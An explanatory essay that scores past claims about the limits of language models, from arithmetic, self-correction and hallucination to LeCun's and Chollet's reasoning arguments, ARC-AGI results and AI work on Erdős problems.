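Models have improved only slightly at answering without written steps. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right this way, but even the best still fail at five-digit ones. Training models to reason first has made a much larger difference. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) found that models that reasoned little or not at all did very poorly at multiplication, with none scoring above 60% on a measure of how many leading digits were right. Results improved only when models could reason at length, using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. The researchers told the models not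 to use calculators, but could not check whether the commercial ones used them anyway.

Reasoning models have quickly become able to handle larger numbers. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that OpenAI's o1 began to struggle with multiplication beyond nine digits, whereas GPT-4o had struggled with four. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of ten language models on 220 problems. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every multiplication right, including those with 20-digit numbers, and made mistakes only when adding numbers of 300 or 1,000 digits.

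Long additions also cause trouble when the prompt asks for just the answer. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models on numbers of up to 100 digits, and accuracy fell with length for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. The models often misaligned the numbers or carried incorrectly when a column came to 9 or 10. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its software splits long numbers into groups of three. The carrying mistakes looked largely independent. If they are, a model that errs with probability *p* in each of *n* columns prone to these mistakes avoids them all with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, that is 90% for 10 such columns and 37% for 100.

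A neural network can avoid such errors. Mohsenvand trained a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, which had solved 23 of the 220 problems unaided, to work on one column at a time. An ordinary program gave the model three cells of a worksheet, the model supplied the digit and the carry, and the program moved on. Only 2,446 such views can occur, so Mohsenvand could check them all. Mohsenvand also proved that a model that handles every view correctly will solve problems of any length, provided the surrounding program is correct. The small model then solved all 220 problems. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication* describes a tiny network that failed at multiplication under standard training but reached 99% accuracy, without written steps, after one addition to its training.

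### Planning and the limits of predicting text

The "Sparks" researchers also thought GPT-4 could not plan ahead in text. They asked for a short poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order and still made grammatical sense. This requires choosing the first line with the last one in mind. GPT-4 chose an ordinary first line, and its reversal was nonsense. The researchers attributed such failures to next-word prediction, which they described as a local process with no view of the whole text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) later listed the poem and story failures from "Sparks" among the arguments against training models this way.

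The explanation was wrong as a general account of next-word prediction. Claude 3.5 Haiku also writes one word at a time, yet Anthropic's experiments showed that it can choose a rhyme before it starts the line. It is still unknown whether models plan much further ahead than a line. The poem is a single example, so it provides no benchmark score to compare with those of later models.

The GPT-3 paper raised a broader doubt about the training objective, saying that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". This meant that models trained only to predict text would eventually stop improving enough. The objective gives every token equal weight, although some matter far more than others, and a useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as predict. The paper proposed learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) and adding images.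 The "Sparks" paper also said that models might need to move beyond next-word prediction.

Developers adopted all three proposals. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback and images, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model of that name to years of work on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as prediction. Adopting these methods doesn't confirm that prediction alone had reached a ceiling, since a company can adopt a useful addition before reaching one. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before the training on human feedback as after it, so prediction alone was still producing gains in 2023. The leading developers have since relied on a mixture of methods, so the claim about prediction alone has never been tested separately.

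OpenAI had no reliable way to tell which limits would last. It forecast GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But it acknowledged in its report that some abilities were hard to predict. On one task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

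### Correcting one's own reasoning

Huang and colleagues asked whether a model can fix its own mistakes without being told it has made any. They had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Earlier researchers had reported gains because they stopped the process as soon as the model answered correctly, which required knowing the correct answer. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%.

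According to Huang and colleagues, the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. When asked to find problems with an answer, such a model may well change a correct answer to a wrong one. The size of the drop depended heavily on the wording of the request. Meta's Llama 2 fell from 62% to 43.5% after one round with one prompt, but only to 58% with another. None of the wordings they tried improved on the first answers. GPT-4 was scored on 200 questions, so its drop on the maths problems amounts to 13 questions.

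Their paper claimed that self-correction made answers worse, but its title included the word "yet", and a year later suitable training reversed the effect. Another Google DeepMind team, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, reported this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Before the training, a second attempt cut Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition maths from 52.6% to 41.4%. Afterwards, it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued that existing models could already self-correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) still describes a "blind spot" that leads models to miss errors in their own output.

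### Confident false answers

GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, but OpenAI warned in its report on the model that it still "hallucinated", or made up facts, and could be confidently wrong. According to the report, the final stages of training may have contributed to this overconfidence. Before those stages, GPT-4 was well *calibrated*: when it gave an answer a probability of 70%, for example, it was right about 70% of the time. The later training made the model more helpful and better behaved, but it also made these probabilities less accurate.

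The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the problem with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions in which models gain points for right answers, lose points for wrong ones and may decline to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test came out, and that the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

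A model can raise its score by knowing more or by guessing less, so a model with a high score may still guess often. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right, the highest share on the list. If its score of 43 is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it got about 24% wrong and declined only about 9%. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those it didn't get right.

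A model does not need to know much to guess less. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the September list, 1%, so it must have declined almost every question it could not answer. Developers can evidently train models to decline, but a model that declines too readily may also withhold answers it would have got right. The warning in GPT-4's report still applies to later models, including the most accurate one on the list.

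### Learning, memory and the appetite for text

OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4 "does not learn from experience" and knew little about events after September 2021, when most of its training text ended. Current models still do not learn from experience in ordinary use. Their parameters stay fixed, even after a week of work on a company's software.

Models can learn in a weaker sense while in use. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" showed that GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, but did not establish whether the model had learned something new or recognised a task from its training. Either way, the effect ends when the examples are no longer in the prompt.

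A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Developers have got around this limit by giving models records to consult. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, used to summarise earlier work when the window filled up, and sometimes lost details such as why a repair had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new method in which the model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search its earlier messages.

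The GPT-4 Technical Report said that GPT-4 "does not learn from experience," and this has remained true of models. Products built on models can keep notes, so a Codex user may well find that the product remembers an earlier mistake. Whether this counts as learning depends on whether one is judging the product or the model. A model with notes starts its next task with the same skills, plus whatever it reads, while people who practise a skill also improve in ways they never write down.

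The GPT-4 Technical Report also listed a limited context window. The standard version of GPT-4 accepted about 8,000 tokens and a longer-context version about 32,000, while some later models accept a million or more. Every context window is still limited, so the claim remains true as written. If OpenAI had said that such models could not read a whole novel at once, later models would have disproved the claim.

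The GPT-3 paper listed as a limitation that language models need far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. Someone who read 100,000 words a day for 80 years would read about 3 billion words, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. Developers have mostly responded by finding more text, and in 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

### Counting the verdicts

The table includes claims that came with a score, an example or a checkable fact about the model. It leaves out vaguer remarks, such as the one that GPT-4 could be gullible. The doubt about next-word prediction appears in two of the papers but is listed only once.

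| Limit | Original evidence | What happened later | Hedge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: everyday physics | Question about cheese in a fridge | Larger models with more kinds of training did well | "seems" | Held for that system but not for successors |
| GPT-3: comparing word meanings | 49.4%, about chance | A larger model passed | None | Held for that system but not for successors |
| GPT-3: reading direction as the cause | Low scores on comparison tasks | A change of design proved unnecessary | "could" | Open |
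| GPT-3: ceiling to predicting text | Argument only | Developers added other training | "may" | Open |
| GPT-3: needs more text than people do | About 300 billion tokens | Developers used far more | None | Held |
| GPT-4: confident false answers | Errors on factual tests | Scores rose, but the best models still give wrong answers | None | Held |
| GPT-4: limited context window | About 8,000 or 32,000 tokens | Windows grew but remain finite | None | Held |
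| GPT-4: no learning from experience | Parameters fixed in use | Notes and search help | None | Held |
| GPT-4: arithmetic without written steps | 58% with single-digit numbers | Newer models manage three-digit multiplication | None | Held for that system but not for successors |
| GPT-4: next-word prediction prevents planning | Failed poem | Experiments found planned rhymes | None | Overturned for short plans |
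| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2: correcting their own reasoning | GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% | Reinforcement learning helped | "yet" | Held for those systems but not for successors |

Of the eleven claims, four held, four held for the systems they described but not for their successors, two are still open, and one, about why a system failed, was wrong. The failures themselves were real, as would be expected, since the researchers had just measured them.

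The authors hedged four claims, using "yet", "may", "seems" and "could" once each. None of the four has proved wrong, but none has held outright. Successors overcame two of the limits, and the other two claims are still open. Of the seven unhedged claims, four held, two did not apply to successors and one was wrong. The hedged claims therefore did better only at avoiding error, and with so few cases even that could be chance. The two groups also differ in subject. The authors stated measured scores and design facts, such as the finite context window, without hedging, and mostly hedged when they were guessing at causes or the future. The word "yet" did affect one verdict. Without it, the title of the self-correction paper would have read as a claim about language models in general, and the reinforcement learning result a year later would have overturned it.

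## Were Yann LeCun and François Chollet right that language models cannot reason?

Developers who list a model's weaknesses in a paper seldom say that the weaknesses will last, but Yann LeCun and François Chollet argued that language models could not reason and that making them bigger would not fix this. Both worked at the time for companies that were building larger models.

Neither LeCun nor Chollet led the work on the models he criticised. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He set up the AI research lab at Facebook, now Meta, in 2013, and was Meta's chief AI scientist when it built the Llama models. But he said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* (January 2022) that he no longer managed the lab day to day and had his own research group. Language was not his subject, and he says in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that it never particularly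 interested him. Chollet was an engineer at Google until November 2024 and wrote Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. Both men knew neural networks far better than most critics did, but they lacked the daily contact with a particular model that the people training it had.

### The object on the table and the seven gears

In the 2022 interview, LeCun gave the example of putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Anyone can see that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this. He concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful the model was, even a "GPT-5000". Because he set no limit on time or size, a single text-trained model that learned it would refute his claim.

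GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could answer the question less than a year later, when OpenAI released the chatbot that November. GPT-3.5 is a better test than GPT-4, which also answered correctly, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text. Most of GPT-3.5's training text also dated from before the interview, so it probably didn't learn the answer from LeCun.

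LeCun's mistake resembles Bar-Hillel's about the box in the pen. He assumed that a model could learn a fact only from a passage that stated it. But people often write about spilled drinks, loaded trays and luggage on trains, and a model can better predict what comes next in such stories if it has learned what happens to objects that rest on other objects. LeCun claimed that this information was missing from text, and a model trained on text had it, whether or not describing the result counts as understanding it.

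In March 2023 LeCun posed a harder puzzle on Twitter. Seven axles stand at equal distances around a circle, each with a gear that meshes with its two neighbours. If gear 3 turns clockwise, which way does gear 7 turn? Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so gear 7 would have to turn clockwise if you count up from gear 3, but anticlockwise if you count down through gears 2 and 1. It can't do both, so none of the gears can move.

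GPT-4 had solved an easier version with the gears in a row, and it tended to treat the circle as a row too. Then one user told it to reason carefully, step by step, and added that the person asking was Yann LeCun, who doubted the power of AIs like it. GPT-4 correctly replied that the gears could not turn. This shows that the first failures came partly from the prompt, though one correct answer is little evidence of how reliable the model was.

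### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known argument is mathematical. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, he calls language models "doomed". He pictures every possible answer as a path through a branching tree, in which the correct answers form a much smaller tree. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the model out of the smaller tree. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, the same formula as for carrying errors in long additions. With *e* = 0.01, the probability is again about 37% for 100 tokens, and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. LeCun added that this was not fixable "without a major redesign".

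The formula assumes that every token carries the same risk of error, whatever came before. In real text, the second half of a long word is nearly certain once the first half is there, while the choice of method in a proof may be very risky. If only five tokens in 100 carry a 1% risk and the rest carry none, the answer is right 95% of the time. This improves the chance of success, but it still decays exponentially because difficult choices keep turning up as the answer gets longer.

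The more important assumption is that a model can never get back into the tree of correct answers. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each token, but after going wrong it recovers with probability 0.1 at each token. Over a long answer, errors and recoveries balance, so the probability *x* of being on the right track satisfies 0.01*x* = 0.1(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 91%. This probability is the same after 100 tokens as after 10,000. With no chance of recovery, it would fall to LeCun's 37% after 100 tokens.

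So the argument depends on whether models can correct themselves, and when LeCun gave the lecture, in March 2024, the evidence supported him. Huang and colleagues had found that GPT-4 made its answers worse when asked to review them. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, six months after the lecture. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described how the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained an experimental model by rewarding correct final answers and a set format. During training, the model began to write much longer solutions, in which it stopped, reconsidered and tried other approaches. Its accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

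LeCun's formula implies that longer answers are more likely to be wrong. Yet in the multiplication tests by Kreitner and colleagues, models did well only when they wrote between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens. If each token had a 1% risk of error, an answer of 5,000 tokens would almost never be right. To be right half the time over 30,000 tokens without correcting anything, a model would need a risk of about 0.002% per token. Either these models make far fewer fatal errors than LeCun supposed, or they correct most of the errors they make.

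Compounding has not disappeared, as the errors in long additions show. LeCun's formula is a good account of work that a model cannot check.

Another point in the slides is that a language model performs a fixed number of computational steps for each token. This is correct, and it probably explains why GPT-4 did so badly at arithmetic when it had to answer immediately. A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, since each token brings another round of computation.

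LeCun's answer, in LeCun and Manyika, is that there is "no search in a pure LLM" (large language model), and that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are no longer pure language models. That describes some systems fairly, but not DeepSeek's. DeepSeek tried a tree search guided by a second network, as in AlphaGo, and reported that it could not get the method to work at scale. The model it released is an ordinary language model that produces one token after another and does its searching in the text it writes. Its training was new, but if new training is enough to count as a "major redesign", then LeCun's claim was compatible with almost any improvement and had little content.

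### Chollet's templates

When LeCun was asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast about Chollet's test of general intelligence, he said it was so far outside his "radar screen" that it was not really relevant in the short term. He also refused to dismiss neural networks as "just statistics", because he thought intelligence might be a particular kind of statistics.

Chollet's objection was closer to the claim that models only look things up, but more subtle. In a 2023 essay on prompt engineering, he compared a language model to a database of millions of small programs absorbed from its training text. In the request "Rephrase this poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rephrase" and "in the style of Shakespeare" pick out a program, and the poem is its input. Because the model stores programs as points in a continuous space, it can also blend them and get useful results from the points in between.

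On Chollet's account, a language model can do much more than look up entries in a table. It can apply a stored program to a poem nobody has seen before, but it cannot put together a new program for a task unlike anything in its training. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills.

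The same paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the second grid in each pair follows from the first by some rule. In one puzzle, the first grid contains green outlines, and in the second the areas they enclose are yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, drawing the answer cell by cell. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that nobody could train on them.

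### The scores from GPT-3 to GPT-6.2 Astra

For years the results seemed to strongly support Chollet. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That June Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw language models as an "off-ramp" on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the general abilities of a person. He and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop had just started ARC Prize, a competition offering a million dollars for progress on the test.

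On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. o3 made six attempts at each puzzle in the first run and 1,024 in the second, using about 55,000 tokens per attempt. OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public training puzzles, which was permitted, but the test puzzles had different rules.

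Chollet changed his position the same day. He wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" and that the model could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also forecast that it might score under 30% on the next version of the test, even with a lot of computing power.

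He was right. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses puzzles in which several rules interact or a rule depends on context. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored 3% on it. Closing this gap took about as long as the final stage of closing the first. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45% that November, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% a year later.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the controls and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a person. ARC Prize reported at the launch that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored below 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted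 in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 18% |
| December 2024 | o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing |
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 45% |
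| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | Leading models | ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 79% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | 100% |

Whether to quote 100% or 70.3% depends on the question. The standard setup is better for comparing models. The adapted setup is a legitimate way to elicit an ability when the question is whether a model has it, provided the setup contains no hints about the particular games. Both figures are far above what any model scored in March.

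### Was it a new method or more scale?

Chollet's defence is that he was right about the models he was describing, and that a new method changed the result. He wrote in December 2024 that nobody could have got o3's score by using more computing power on GPT-4. There is good evidence for this. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model without reasoning training when it was released in February 2025, scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. Years of increasing the size of models and the amount of training text had raised the score from zero to 10%, and training models to reason raised it above 75% within months.

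But the older models could do more than their scores suggested. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle. He ran them on the example grids and kept those that reproduced the examples. GPT-4o scored 43% this way, compared with 5% when it answered directly. Chollet deserves some of the credit, since he had long recommended combining neural networks with a search through programs. Still, the programs came from a language model that supposedly could not put together new ones. Perhaps it only recombined familiar pieces of code, but that was enough to solve many of the puzzles.

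Some of the failures may have had little to do with reasoning. Language models receive the grids as long strings of digits, and Mikel Bober-Irizar, who had competed on ARC, found in 2024 that the models' scores dropped steeply as the grids got larger. People find large grids only slightly harder than small ones. A model that misidentifies which digit is above which will fail a puzzle even if it has inferred the rule.

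Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, perhaps with a second model to judge them, in which case it would not be a plain language model. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and that o3 took the same training further. McAleese was in a much better position to know, and DeepSeek's results show that such training is enough to produce long, self-correcting reasoning.

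The defence therefore works for Chollet's claim about present ability, because the models of 2020 to 2024, used in the ordinary way, could not solve his puzzles. It works less well for his "off-ramp" claim, because the systems that did solve them were language models with further training. He deserves credit for building a test that could prove him wrong, and for admitting that it had on the day it happened.

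### LeCun's case in 2026

LeCun has not revised his view in the same way. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he still regards language models as a dead end. He now has a commercial reason to say so, because after leaving Meta he became executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that builds *world models*, which predict how a situation will change if someone takes a given action. But he said the same at Meta, where his view conflicted with the company's strategy.

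LeCun has never doubted that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but he objects to one way of getting there. In a debate reported by The Decoder, he argued that predicting the next token works for language because a dictionary is finite, so a model can give every entry a probability, but that nobody can list everything that might happen next in a video. His opponent, Adam Brown of Google, pointed out that language models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. That is a good reply to the claim that they can't reason, but it doesn't answer LeCun's point about the physical world.

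LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). When a camera pans across a room, a model can predict roughly what the rest of the room looks like but not the exact texture of the floor. A JEPA learns to summarise each part of the video and to predict one summary from another, so it can ignore unpredictable details.

LeCun often supports his case with a calculation. In the 2024 slides, he compared a language model's 20 terabytes of training text with what a four-year-old has seen. He estimated that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, for a total of about 1,100 terabytes, or 50 times as much as the model. He used the same rate in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, where he concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing the world. By November 2026, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*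 (2026), he had lowered the rate to 2 megabytes a second and raised the training text to about 100 terabytes, which makes the two amounts roughly equal.

LeCun's conclusion stayed the same while the ratio fell from 50:1 to 1:1, so it probably never depended much on the ratio. Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because one second of vision is nearly identical to the next. People who are blind from birth grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else without any visual data, though LeCun could reply that their touch, hearing and bodies supply what text lacks.

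LeCun's strongest recent evidence is an experiment in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026). The paper starts from a finding that language models and image models organise the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. To measure this similarity, researchers take about a thousand pictures with matching texts. For each picture, they find the ten others that an image model treats as most similar. They do the same for the texts with a text model, then count how many of the ten match. About 1% would match by chance.

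Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, scored 15.4%. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 18.4% after training on less than a hundredth as much text. The researchers had trained it to produce similar summaries for different descriptions of the same picture. When they used both methods to train models on the same text, next-word prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to reach the same agreement.

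These are good experiments, and they suggest that next-word prediction is an inefficient way to learn how pictures relate to each other, but they do not measure reasoning. A score of 18.4% means that fewer than two neighbours in ten agree, and the small model produces summaries, not answers to questions. It also had some help from pictures, because its training data identified which texts described the same image, and an image-captioning program built on Meta's Llama 3 had written many of those texts. That help does not explain the whole result, since a next-word model that saw pairs of captions in a smaller experiment hardly improved.

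The result counts against LeCun's older claim in one respect, because the winning model never saw an image. It learned from text how an image model would group a set of pictures, and the large language models learned some of this too. If text can supply that information, the weakness LeCun found lies in the training objective, and he needs another argument for his statement that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

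The paper also includes a theorem that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data will learn the same representation apart from a rotation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the theorem does not cover the experiments, because it assumes that each description determines the whole scene, and a caption leaves out most of a picture. Li also shows that even where this assumption holds, if both descriptions in every pair belong to exactly the same state of the world, the training goal is usually so easy to satisfy that two networks can reach it perfectly and learn representations that have nothing in common. Li accepts the experiments as evidence about which training pairs work better.

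Some of the coverage went much further than the results. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, quoted an influencer saying "Yann LeCun was right". A comparison of how models group captions can't show that world models will reason better than language models, though LeCun may be right that they will learn physics faster.

### Which claims are settled?

If reasoning means working through a new problem in several steps and noticing mistakes along the way, language models can now do it, and the claim that they never would was wrong. If it means doing so the way people do, or with an intuitive understanding of the physical world, neither LeCun nor Chollet has proposed a test that would settle the question. "Human-level" is no easier to define. Because the leading developers now train on images as well, nobody may ever find out how capable a model trained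 only on text could become.

| Claim | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: no model trained on text will learn that a pushed table carries its objects | Future limits | Overturned |
| LeCun: each token gets a fixed amount of computation | Mechanism | Held |
| LeCun: compounding errors are not fixable without a major redesign | Future limits | Overturned, unless new training counts as a redesign |
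| LeCun: training on text alone will never give human-level AI | Future limits | Open |
| LeCun: learning physics requires predicting summaries, not every detail | Future limits | Open |
| Chollet: language models retrieve and blend stored programs | Mechanism | Open; it fits the early ARC scores, but so do other explanations |
| Chollet: language models cannot solve puzzles with new rules | Present ability | Held for models used in the ordinary way up to 2024, but not for successors |
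| Chollet: language models are an off-ramp on the path to AGI | Future limits | Open, though much less plausible since o3 |

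## How did the doubts that developers voiced in 2025 hold up?

By early 2025 reasoning models could pass hard exams in mathematics and science, and the builders who doubted them had shifted their doubts to abilities that exams do not measure. Some said that language models could not discover anything new, and others said that they were little help with unusual code. These claims are easier to score than claims about "reasoning", because a proof of an open problem can be shown to be right or wrong. The evidence came within two years.

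### LeCun, Wolf and Frosst on invention

In March 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Big Technology Podcast that language models might come to answer any question a reasonable person would ask. He said it would feel like having someone with a PhD beside you, but it would really be "a system with gigantic memory and retrieval ability", not one that "can invent solutions to new problems". He separated three research skills: remembering that an old textbook solves a similar equation, solving a problem that someone sets you, and asking the right question. He thought language models were very good at remembering, not good at solving new problems, and even worse at asking questions.

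LeCun was talking about later models as well as current ones. He expected AI to solve new problems eventually, but said that invention takes abilities "you're not going to get from LLMs". He said LLMs might at most be one component of an inventive system. He also ruled out reaching human-level AI by scaling up language models within two years, a period that ends in March 2027.

He was partly endorsing an essay from the same month, *The Einstein AI model*, in which Thomas Wolf argued that current trends would produce "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts and develops AI models. He had been a top student and then, by his own account, a mediocre researcher, because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thought language models had the same weakness, since they filled gaps between things people already knew but had not produced new knowledge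 "by connecting previously unrelated facts". Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, reported that he still held this view in June.

Wolf was "quite convinced" that AI would soon produce a formal proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, but he said in advance that this would not count as the kind of breakthrough he meant. He suggested that a real breakthrough in mathematics might connect unrelated fields and so open up a new area of research.

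At least one new result already existed when the two men spoke. In December 2023 Google DeepMind had published FunSearch, a system in which a language model wrote short programs, an ordinary program scored them, and the model then tried to improve on the best. FunSearch improved on mathematicians' best solution to one case of a well-known puzzle about sets of points. LeCun could fairly reply that the language model was only one component and that the result depended heavily on the scoring program.

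Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, told the New York Times in May 2025 that current technology was "not sufficient" to reach AGI. Slashdot quoted his remarks in *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*. He described current systems as "things that take in words and predict the next most likely word", and said this was "very different from what you and I do".

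That description was already slightly out of date. Reasoning models still produce one token at a time, but reinforcement learning makes the tokens that led to correct answers more probable. The most likely next word is therefore no longer simply the one a human writer would most likely have used. Frosst did not say such systems could never make a discovery, so a discovery would not refute him.

### Ten solutions that already existed

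OpenAI staff soon announced a result that seemed to refute LeCun and Wolf, but they had misdescribed it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered through his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper containing a solution. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

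Sellke correctly wrote that the problems were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom's reply that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", since the model had found references he didn't know about. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers had already repeated the claim by the time Weil deleted his post.

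"Lookup" describes those ten solutions well, as does LeCun's phrase about memory and retrieval. Still, this kind of lookup can take more than matching keywords. Google's Gemini later solved problem 1089 by finding an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose author had not realised that it answered Erdős's question. Finding it required connecting two differently worded statements about the same thing.

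### New proofs in 2026

Two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made the next attempts with publicly available models. On Christmas morning 2025 they posted an AI proof of Erdős problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977. On 4 January they had a solution to problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier one. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they misled it into treating the problem as easier than it was. Anyone who had tested the model by telling it the truth about the problem could have concluded that it lacked the ability.

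For a while, AI systems still found existing solutions more often than they produced new ones. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems marked open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine. Howlett wrote in February that AI had helped to reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly by searching the literature, and that it was "nowhere near" solving major open problems.

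Three months later, on 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the greatest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a plane. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points, and most mathematicians believed him. The model found arrangements that exceed his limit, using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the leading journals without hesitation.

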